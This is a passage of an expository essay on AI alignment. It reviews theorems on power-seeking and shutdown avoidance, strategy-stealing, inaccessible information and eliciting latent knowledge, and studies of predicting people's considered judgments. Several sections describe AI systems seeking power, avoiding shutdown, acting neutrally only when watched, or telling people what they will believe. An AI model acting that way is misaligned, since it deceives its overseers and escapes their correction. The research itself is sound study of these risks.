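Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. POWER is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

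In the paper's example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two main states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and must return there after each visit to the other. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. The right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the left-hand room has a POWER of about 0.58, because the agent can spend only half its time in the state where it can't stay, even when that state is better.

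The theorem rests on a symmetry argument, which runs as follows.

1. Take any reward function that makes the left-hand room the better choice.
2. Swap the rewards between matching states in the two rooms.
3. The right-hand room is now the better choice, because it allows everything the left-hand room does and also lets the agent stay in the second state.
4. Two different reward functions never turn into the same one after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour the right as favour the left.

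Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They also prove that an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is only one final state and there are usually several others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't choose perfectly, covering a wide range of decision procedures that somebody can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal.

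The original theorem covers perfectly optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents will take resources from others. They also give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals, so the theorem doesn't show that optimal agents will always head for the state with the highest POWER. A state's POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals that can be achieved extremely well from that state can raise it, even if most goals are better achieved from elsewhere.

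### Two doors

A simpler example shows what the symmetry argument relies on. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to three outcomes from which an agent can choose. The agent's value for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately.

The best of the four outcomes is equally likely to be any of them, so it is behind the second door with probability 3/4. The expected value of the best of *n* such draws is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the second door is worth 3/4 on average and the first is worth 1/2. The probability doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, because any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value behind the second door.

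Small changes to the example can remove the preference for the second door.

| Assumption | Chance that an agent prefers the second door | Average value of the first door | Average value of the second door |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The three outcomes are the same in all but name | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The agent gets one of the three at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opening the second door costs 0.25 | About 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
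| The agent is sure to value the first outcome at 0.9 | 27% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Options help only if they really differ, somebody can choose among them, they don't use too many resources, and nobody already knows that they won't serve the goal.

The numbers also mean different things for different agents. For someone predicting a stranger's choice, 75% is a forecast. An agent that already knows what it wants needs neither the forecast nor the average, and opens the door with its favourite outcome behind it. The averages matter most to an AI working for people who haven't decided what they want. It should prefer the second door because they can choose once they know, which gives an expected gain of 0.25.

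ARC's AI is in that position, so it has a better reason to average over goals than most of the agents the theorems describe. But it should average only over what people might plausibly conclude, which is a much narrower range than every possible way of valuing outcomes. People are unlikely to conclude that they would have preferred extinction, and the AI can use that when judging plans, as well as the number of options each plan leaves open.

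### What the philosophers' criticisms imply

Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any particular agent by counting reward functions. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. He gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that would make him commit a crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

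This objection is decisive for an agent with a fixed goal, because the count is irrelevant. If the agent's goal is unknown, the objection's force depends on where the goal came from. The count is a good guide if training could as easily have produced one assignment of values as another, but a poor one if training reliably favours some of them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but they suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

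Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is some evidence that a model can understand which goals people have in mind, but weak evidence about what a model will do when it is acting on its own and a forbidden method would work.

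He also objects to how the theorems count options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move freely but never leave, and does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can keep agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much the same. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but it means we can't learn much from the fact that shutdown is only one state. The second row of the table above shows the same problem. An AI keeping options open for people therefore needs some idea of which differences they will care about, or it may save a thousand versions of one future and lose another entirely.

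Most of Thorstad's argument is about how dangerous rivals will be. He doubts that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. If he is right, ARC's task is easier, because fewer rivals would be competing for the long-run future.

Gallow's results bear more directly on what an aligned AI should do. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which choices they would make rational. In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. Even when desires are random, he finds that three kinds of choice have an advantage:

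- Choices that leave less to chance.
- Choices that preserve her present desires.
- Choices that give her more choices later.

He finds no such advantage for survival, cognitive improvement, technology or resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would just delay the delivery.

Leaving less to chance gives a plan only a small advantage. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome or either of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes, and her values for all five outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve. The certain outcome is the best choice about 37% of the time, and each coin flip about 32%. A coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it is rarely as good as the best single outcome.

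For an agent with an unknown goal, this complicates the case for gathering influence. Winning influence gives people more choices later, which favors seeking it, but competing for it is usually a gamble, which counts against it. Neither effect matters to an agent with a fixed goal as simple as delivering milk. Gallow's conclusion has limited force here because he asks what is likely when every desire is possible, while the people ARC's AI serves have needs that aren't random. They eat, live together and can lose a war, so resources are much more likely to be useful to them than to Sia.

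The tendency to preserve desires is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an unaligned AI may hold its aims less firmly than people usually assume, and people who change their minds as they reflect would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Power that can't be ranked

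Even a careful agent that wants more power may be unable to tell which of two plans gives it more. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) compares positions by the lotteries they offer, meaning the probabilities they assign to final outcomes. He considers agents with random goals and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no preference is impossible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

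If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely like this, because each action rules out something that another would have allowed.

He therefore tries a looser definition, which lets an agent relabel the outcomes before comparing two positions, much as Turner and colleagues do. It can fail even in a tiny example. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

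- 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.
- 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes the same as the first lottery from going down. Apart from the labels, then, going down offers everything that going up does, plus one more lottery. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make it more likely to go down.

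Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two plans in a case with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each plan.

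| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants help reaching the one good one.

This is the most serious of the three philosophers' criticisms for ARC, because people could reach either verdict. They might conclude that nearly any future without a catastrophe is about equally good, in which case the AI should put much of its resources into defence. Or they might conclude that most peaceful futures lose nearly all the value they could have had, in which case it should put more into being able to steer towards the few that don't. Both plans leave people in control, so a rule that just prefers control can't choose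 between them. Christiano and colleagues claimed only a rough ranking, which limits what their AI can do with it.

Tarsney's proof matters less when the stakes are very high. Whatever an agent wants, being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is better than nearly any other position it could be in. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts a lot about AI systems if they have a good chance of getting that much power. It may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much and seeking power is risky. Similarly, helping humanity keep control of the long-run future is a good plan for an aligned AI under almost any verdict, but whether it should help one company outgrow another depends much more on what the owners want.

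### Investments that suit only one goal

Some goals require early spending on one particular thing, which a flexible agent might not do. Suppose ten languages are about to die out, and keeping each one alive until people decide what they value costs 20 units. Once a language dies out, there will be no native speakers left to learn it from. An AI has 100 units to spend on behalf of people who might come to care about any of the ten. Saving five languages would leave it nothing to invest, while investing everything would mean losing all ten.

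A community that already knows which language it cares about pays 20 to keep it and invests the other 80. If investments double before people decide, it ends up with 160 and its language. The AI, which doesn't know, can invest everything and end up with 200 but no languages, or spend everything on keeping five languages. Not knowing the goal leaves the AI worse off here because each option costs money to keep open and there are too many to keep them all.

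This doesn't necessarily put people behind an unaligned rival. A paperclip maker that builds a wire factory has tied up its money in something hard to use for anything else, which may make it a weaker competitor. Early investments threaten people when they consume something people might later want or settle a question permanently. An AI can prevent some of these losses by blocking irreversible steps, but doing so uses up influence, and the AI still has to guess which steps would matter.

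### Checking that an AI helps every goal equally

Evan Hubinger, whose measure of optimization power tests whether developers can aim a training procedure equally well at different goals, also proposed a related check that he calls value-neutrality verification. The aim is to find out whether an optimization process would help some goals more than others if it worked for each in turn. Let *f*(*y*) be what the process does when its goal is *y*, and let *Vy* be how well things go by the standard of *y*. The check compares the gains over doing nothing:

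neutrality = the standard deviation, across all goals *y*, of [*Vy*(*f*(*y*)) − *Vy*(doing nothing)].

A low standard deviation means that the process helps every goal about equally, which an average such as POWER doesn't show. Suppose one system gives three goals gains of 5, 5 and 5, and another gives them 12, 3 and 0. Both average 5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 5.1 for the second. If the third goal turns out to be what people finally want, the second system will have been useless to them.

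Hubinger thought the check could help an AI compete. It may need to follow strategies it can't easily justify to its overseers. If it could show that a strategy doesn't favour any goal over the others, they might allow the strategy without understanding every step.

The check has several problems. Some goals are impossible, so no system can help with them. Adding perpetual motion machines to the list gives the even-handed system gains of 5, 5, 5 and 0, which raises its standard deviation from 0 to about 2.2, although it is no less fair than before. An AI that expected the test might also behave neutrally only while it was being watched. And a neutral move may not exist. If half the destinations in a maze lie behind a one-way door on the left and the other half behind one on the right, an agent that goes through either door will help some goals and defeat others.

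### Assistants that widen a person's choices

Some researchers have built assistants on the assumption that a person is better off with more control, whatever she wants. These assistants try to raise a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can affect her surroundings, and don't try to work out her goal.

*AvE* (2020) describes an early version called Assistance via Empowerment, which adds a measure of the person's empowerment to ordinary reinforcement learning. The assistant makes it easier for her to reach her goal by herself. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also developed a substitute that takes less. They tested the method with real users and believed this was the first successful use of the idea with people in an assistance task. The method could not outperform an oracle, a comparison system that knew the person's goal, as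 we would expect if knowing the goal helps. Like the oracle, a competitor with a fixed goal knows what it is trying to achieve.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) provides a theoretical guarantee and a method that can handle larger problems. Suppose a person acts as if she were maximizing a reward, and every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the possible states is equally likely to be hers. Then maximizing her empowerment over a long enough period gives a lower bound on the square of her average reward. This guarantee is about the average over goals, like the 3/4 in the two-door example, and relies on much the same assumption. It gives little assurance to a person with unusual goals. Someone trying to give up gambling may be better off with fewer choices, and Gallow observes that more options take longer to consider and can make other people resentful.

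An agent can also gain choices in ways that harm others. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games involving an agent and only one human, in which an agent that minimized the human's empowerment acted as an adversary and one that maximized it was helpful.

Tarsney argues that one agent's power doesn't always take away from another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with whatever anybody else suggested, all of them have complete power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person can get what she wants only if the others can't prevent it.

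An assistant could do harm without meaning to. For example, Anna can reach two rooms and Ben can reach three. Anna's assistant moves a heavy box out of her way and leaves it in a corridor that Ben needs, so she can now reach four rooms and he can reach only one. If each room has a random value between 0 and 1, the value of her best room rises on average from 0.67 to 0.80, while his falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The assistant has raised Anna's empowerment, which was all it was trying to do, but Ben has lost more than she gained.

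An assistant that added up the average value of each person's best room would have left the box where it was, because moving it lowers the total from 1.42 to 1.30. That rule solves this case, but someone would have to decide that Ben's choices count as much as Anna's. An AI gathering influence for a whole society would face the same question whenever it helped one group ahead of another, and how much each group should count is one of the things people are supposed to settle later.

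## Can anyone tell which plans leave people in control?

An AI that gathers influence for people has to judge whether they would really control that influence. Even a plan that keeps pace with every rival doesn't help them if nobody can tell it apart from plans that only seem to leave people in charge.

Christiano set out this problem in 2020, a year before ARC published the vault example. Suppose an unaligned AI has a plan, A, that leads to many paperclips. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, people have a matching plan, A\*, that would help them get what they want in the long run without putting them behind in the short run. But if an AI can work out that A leads to paperclips and nobody can work out that A\* leads to human flourishing, only the unaligned AI has a plan it can act on. A Hex player who receives a winning strategy can follow it and see that she has won, but people who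 receive A\* may never be able to see whether it is working.

### Facts that nobody can check

Christiano calls facts like the one about A\* inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it themselves using other accessible facts. It is also accessible by transfer, when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check also correctly answers one they can't. Everything else is inaccessible. Accessibility is a matter of degree, since some facts are harder to check than others. The table gives some of his examples.

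| Probably accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| How senators will vote | Which alliances and agreements hold in the senate |
| What appears on a computer screen | Whether someone has compromised the computer |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |

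A model that predicts Alice's words well probably represents her thoughts in some form, because her thoughts explain her words. But it needs extra machinery to describe those thoughts in language, and it can predict her words without that machinery. People also have knowledge they can't explain. A programmer may be good at guessing which code will be hard to maintain, even if the only reason she can give for trusting a guess is that her guesses have usually been right.

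Developers could try to train a model to report such facts by rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with one another. As with the vault, the model could earn the reward by giving whatever answers people would believe. Christiano worried that this may be easier to learn, because it only redirects a prediction the model can already make, whereas honest reporting requires the extra machinery.

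### Why hidden facts decide the competition

If honesty were the only concern, people could ignore whatever an AI won't report truthfully and judge its plans by results they can check. Christiano argues that anyone who did this would lose to rivals who didn't.

He imagines a company that makes every decision by running experiments to see what improves numbers it can easily measure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its research would stall, it would lose customers' goodwill, regulators would turn against it, and eventually nobody would want to work there. An AI that people judge by checkable results would run their affairs in much the same way. It might raise this year's profits by leaking a secret or alienating an important ally, and competitors could offer it deals with hidden drawbacks.

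An unaligned AI doesn't have to have the same problem. People need a specific quantity to be accessible, namely how well things are going for them, but an unaligned AI becomes dangerous if any long-term goal that rewards gathering influence is accessible. For example, a system trained to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might also turn out to predict it over the next 50 years. It could then plan to increase that total using everything it has learned, including facts that it can't or won't report.

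The argument requires that people care about facts they can't check, that those facts give a competitive advantage, and that some AI can use them to pursue a long-term goal. Christiano thought the danger would disappear if, for example, people could justify nearly all important conclusions by explicit reasoning, but he was sceptical that this would last as systems improved. He admitted that the argument was informal and that somebody might well find a solution in one of its gaps.

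This meant that competing required getting knowledge out of a model, the problem ARC took up in its work on the vault. The difficulty also affects act-based agents. Christiano agreed with a commenter that short-term preferences-on-reflection may be inaccessible too, because they depend on how good a situation actually is. He therefore doubted that iterated amplification could be enough on its own, because some knowledge would never come up when a person deliberates with her AI assistants, and AIs trained on those deliberations would never learn it.

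One reviewer of Christiano's argument was more pessimistic, suspecting that safety and performance inevitably trade off, so any method of unlocking hidden knowledge would either create a new way to attack the system or make it perform worse. He hoped instead for a period in which people deploy aligned AI and nobody deploys a dangerous unaligned one, which would give them time to build defences. Neither side has a proof. If the reviewer is right, an aligned AI can't fully match its rivals, and people also need a lead or an agreement.

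### Whether simple questions are enough

Influence often depends on things whose value is hard to see. The same commenter mentioned control of strategic locations, reputations, and technologies that take a long time to develop, and asked what would happen if a user didn't realise that one of these was valuable. Christiano counted this as part of the alignment problem, because if unaligned AIs see that a resource matters and aligned ones don't, or can't connect it with what their users want, people have failed to build a competitive aligned AI.

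ARC proposes asking simple questions about a plan's results, so that nobody has to understand the reasons behind it. Suppose an AI runs a shipping company and has two plans. The cash plan earns $10 million next year. The harbour plan earns $6 million and spends the other $4 million on a berth in a quiet port, because the AI foresees a change in trade that the owners couldn't understand even if it explained.

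| Question | Cash plan | Harbour plan |
|---|---|---|
| Are the owners safe and in charge next year? | Yes | Yes |
| How much does the company earn next year? | $10 million | $6 million |
| Are the owners safe and in charge in year ten? | No, a rival has forced them out | Yes |

Answers about next year favour the cash plan. The question about year ten is no harder to understand, and an honest answer to it shows that buying the berth is better, although the owners still don't know why. Simple questions can therefore rank plans that nobody understands, provided that the AI answers them about a late enough date.

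"In charge" is a vaguer idea than "alive". Christiano and colleagues deal with vague ideas by asking why things look the way they do. If somebody asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate, people may disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but they can ask whether this one came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. The researchers hope that people could check in a similar way that human reflection is working properly. The shipping company's owners could ask whether the managers obeyed an instruction because the owners gave it, and whether someone had first arranged for the owners to want it.

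Such questions would catch a crude deception but could miss a subtle one. ARC lets an AI attribute to chance anything that people can't understand, so the answers might never reveal a rival that influenced the owners by unfamiliar means.

The questions also can't distinguish between two plans that both keep people in charge but leave them with different amounts of influence. Another commenter suggested measuring a person's resources by how well they could do on average across many possible goals, which is the idea behind Turner's POWER. Christiano agreed that anyone who could measure this would be making progress. But the measure depends on how well the person would do at goals they will never pursue, so people can't check it either. Christiano also thought it left out important things, such as whether the person's deliberation is sound.

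An AI could get round this by predicting what people would say about their position once they had the time and knowledge to judge it. It would need to predict these considered judgments well, an ability researchers have tested on a small scale.

### Predicting what people say after more thought

An early attempt came from Ought, a research organisation, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues wanted to use fast, easily collected judgments to predict slow ones, which people reach by reasoning, research or discussion (*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018). Their aim was close to Christiano's. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes the action people would most approve of after slow judgment.

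The researchers gave volunteers two kinds of question. In the estimation task, they judged how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over another 60 seconds and a further 180. In the politics task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, in stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could search the web. The estimation data contained 18,577 judgments from 619 people, and the politics data 7,974 from 594.

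Algorithms then had to predict the slow answers, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Estimation | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgments in its training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same algorithm, with about 3% of them | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the correct answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |
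| Predict people's average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm cut the error by 29% in the estimation task and 10% in the politics task. It still did better than guessing when almost all the slow judgments were missing, which was the effect the researchers were looking for. But it worked by pooling other people's answers to the same question, and it ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It would therefore be useless to an AI trying to predict what people will conclude in a thousand years, because nobody has answered that question yet.

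The last two rows show that knowing the correct answers helps only a little in predicting what people will say. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the right answer did much worse than always predicting 50%. Today's language models could probably answer many of these questions, but even knowing every correct answer cut the error by only about a fifth.

Evans and colleagues reported that their data had serious limitations. Slow answers differed less from fast ones than the team had hoped, and the team couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise. They recommended harder tasks and questions about people's own preferences. They had tried one such question, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their work, but too few took part. The project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, linked the work to iterated distillation and amplification,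 and now lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

Language models have since made it possible to simulate the deliberation itself. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether six models could do this for the South Korean public. They first gave a model 640 fictional Korean profiles and asked it eight policy questions from national surveys. Its answers were off by 29 percentage points on average for each demographic group. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the model got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51.

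They then simulated a 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, a sample of citizens gives its opinions, studies balanced material, discusses the issue and answers again. For each model, they created 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

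| Stage | Real panel | Agents, across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After the study material | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

The panel wanted to resume construction, and all six groups of agents ended up against it. Discussion seemed to matter little, since agents who never saw one another's arguments finished within nine points of those who debated. Agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when it had no stated source.

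This is strong evidence against using such agents to stand in for a public, but weaker evidence about what an AI could predict if developers trained it for the purpose. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave each agent only five facts about the person it represented. The simulated session was also much less extensive than the real one, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators.

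A different experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), measured how language models influence what people think. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, three quarters of them about policy and the rest about travel. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. On average, opinions moved in directions similar to those in the polls, and talking about travel had no such effect. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, so a short talk with a model may move people some of the way towards what they would think after deliberating.

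The resemblance was incomplete because the conversations, unlike the earlier polls, didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model might move opinions in the same direction as deliberation through a quite different process, and they advise against training models to score well on the comparison. An AI rewarded for producing the expected change of mind could learn to produce it by manipulation.

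All of this assumes there is a considered opinion to predict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on research suggesting that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, and proposes using language models to guide that reflection. If people do form preferences this way, their verdict on the distant future may depend heavily on how they reach it, and an AI would have to predict the whole process.

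### Judging advice by what happens next

Instead of predicting a verdict directly, an AI can predict what its action will lead to and let somebody judge the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on models that advise shoppers. Developers commonly train models on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, so a model can earn a high rating by making a bad choice sound good. The researchers compared two ways of scoring advice:

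- Foresight: how well the shopper expects things to turn out, given what she believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight: how well things turn out when a separate predictive model simulates her decision and its result.

A lie can raise the first score by changing what she believes. The second score depends on a prediction that a lie can't change, so the advisor has no reason to deceive her, even if the prediction is somewhat inaccurate. The method resembles ARC's idea of decoupling, though here the judge is the same shopper after she learns how her purchase turned out.

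In a typical case, a shopper wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer was 8K. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were, while the model trained on hindsight told her that none was. The researchers scored each decision 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if she bought something without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

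They then had 200 people shop with one model or the other, and told the buyers afterwards whether they had got what they needed.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
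| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both advisors at first, so immediate ratings would have given no warning. The hindsight model also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although it had trained only on shopping.

But the consequence was a single fact that the designers already knew and the shopper could understand without help. A language model stood in for the human judge during training, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

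This also conflicts with Google DeepMind's loan experiment, in which basing approval on the finished result led the model back to hinting at nationality. Hindsight helps when the judge can see a bad result, as with the televisions, but does harm when the judge can see the good result and not the forbidden method behind it, as with the loans. The gains and costs of influence are often like the loan case, because a judge who looks at next year's accounts will see the profit but may never learn that the AI alienated an ally to earn it.

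### The distance still to cover

Scoring plans by their consequences requires a truthful account of those consequences, which again depends on eliciting what the AI knows. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving this problem or understand much better what made it difficult. In 2026, Ward, Rapoport and colleagues were still working on a formal definition of the task.

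Christiano and colleagues also expected errors in the training data to cause trouble. If the people who label the examples make a systematic mistake, a model that reports what they would believe will match the labels better than an honest one. They estimated that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, the labels are safe only if their error rate is well below one in 10,000. They hoped to reach that rate by penalising only clearly wrong answers and by training other models to point out how a labeller might be mistaken.

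The experiments on considered judgment and hindsight cover minutes of thought, three days of discussion and the purchase of a television. Nobody can check a prediction about what people will conclude in a thousand years, so an AI could only learn to make one by generalizing from predictions that can be checked. Christiano thought a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day might also predict the next year correctly, but he called this kind of transfer dicey and didn't know whether long-term predictions would be accessible. Another commenter added that even correct transfer doesn't help much if people can't tell it from incorrect transfer.

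A more hopeful commenter pointed out that people already make a similar assumption. Anyone who trusts what a person would say after thinking for a very long time assumes that human reasoning keeps working when it runs far longer than anyone has tested. He thought AI systems would probably inherit this property. That would help them reason, but it wouldn't settle whose goals they pursued.

ARC's AI doesn't need to predict later opinions in any detail, so its task is easier than the one the Korean agents failed. A model could be 30 points off on support for nuclear power and still correctly predict that nearly everyone would object to losing control of their country. But none of these experiments tested whether a model can identify which plans lead to that loss.

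Researchers might be able to test predictions that span decades by using past cases. They could give a model the information available to a company's owners in, say, 1990, ask it which of several plans would leave them in control twenty years later, and compare its answers with what happened to companies that followed similar plans. The researchers would have to keep the outcomes out of the model's training data, which would be hard with existing models. All six models in the Korean study had already learned what the panel decided.

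## What human needs, scruples and spending cost in a race

An AI that could tell which plans leave people in control would still have to provide for those people. They need food, clean air and protection, they object to some ways of making money, and they want to enjoy part of their wealth while they are alive. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips has none of these demands to meet. If serving people takes a fixed amount of resources, a majority with 99% of the world's resources can easily spare it, but if that amount grows as fast as everyone's wealth, even a tiny rival will eventually overtake the majority.

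### People as a weak point

Christiano imagined an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague or to ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. An aligned AI has to prevent such attacks because people want to live and because it relies on them to work out what they want. "Do what Alice wants" is a simple goal only while Alice is there to ask, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can store its whole goal on any computer that survives.

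Machines may be vulnerable too, since they depend on complex infrastructure such as power stations and chip factories. Christiano thought that, as a last resort, an aligned AI could put some people in cold storage and revive them later. Most people would be very unhappy with a world that needed this, and he thought it almost certainly wouldn't come to that. The option limits what a rival can gain by threatening extinction, but people in storage can't deliberate, so using it would delay the verdict the AI is waiting for.

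A rival could manipulate Alice instead of killing her. Her AI defines its goal by her wishes, so changing what she wants also redirects the AI. She could protect herself by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings. Christiano expected people to accept physical isolation from something dangerous fairly readily, but to find it a much greater sacrifice to stop talking to one another. Isolation would also be a particular problem for ARC's plan, because people need to hear new arguments to reach a wiser verdict.

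Some values also spread more easily than others, even if nobody is attacking an AI. For example, Christiano suggests that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" may be easier to argue for than a subtle mixture of concerns. Its supporters can gain influence by talking to people in a way that those with subtler values can't copy.

Christiano didn't regard every such change as a loss, since he approved of some kinds of argument and expected later generations to be wiser in some ways. But if somebody had searched every possible argument for one that convinced people to maximize complexity, he wouldn't have accepted the result just because it had convinced them.

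In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this problem to get worse. An ideology used to need living people to spread it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could spread ideas without human followers, and could test new versions faster than societies learn to resist them. They are extrapolating from how culture has worked so far, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

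Food and shelter cost about the same however rich a rival becomes. But protection from plagues and propaganda may have to improve as attackers do, and its cost would then grow with the economy.

### Spending now and saving for later

People also want things that have nothing to do with the long-run future. In Christiano's example, humans hold 99% of resources and an AI holds 1%. If the AI spends everything on influencing the future and the humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the humans use 9.9% of all resources against the AI's 1%, so the AI gets 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence. Christiano put it at roughly 10% and called this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic logic of strategy-stealing.

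It is a one-time advantage if the two sides divide up the future once. If they invest and reinvest, the gap can keep growing. Suppose all capital earns the same return *r*. People reinvest 90% of their returns and spend the rest, while the AI reinvests everything. After *t* years,

human capital = 99 × e^(0.9*rt*) and AI capital = e^(*rt*).

They are equal when e^(0.1*rt*) = 99, which gives

*t* = ln(99)/(0.1*r*).

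At a return of 5% this takes about 919 years, and at 100% it takes about 46. After the same length of time again, the AI would own 99% of everything. The table shows how the time to equality depends on how much people spend.

| Share of returns that people spend | Years until the AI catches up, at a 5% return | Years at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,190 | 460 |
| 10% | 919 | 46 |
| 50% | 184 | 9 |
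| 90% | 102 | 5 |

So the advantage isn't always one-time, even though nobody in this model threatens or deceives anyone. Whether Christiano is right depends on how people spend.

Suppose people need a fixed amount, such as one unit a year, however rich they become. At a 5% return, they can set aside 20 of their 99 units to cover this forever and reinvest the income from the other 79. The AI's share then settles at 1/80, or about 1.3%. At a 100% return, they need to set aside only one unit, and the AI ends up with about 1%. Faster growth makes fixed needs easier to meet, but spending a constant share of income becomes more dangerous.

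People also differ in patience. Suppose a tenth of human wealth, or 9.9 units, belongs to people who reinvest everything, and everyone else spends all their returns. The patient people's wealth grows as fast as the AI's, so the AI's share settles at 1/10.9, again about 9%. If the patient people held only 1% of human wealth, the AI would end up with about half.

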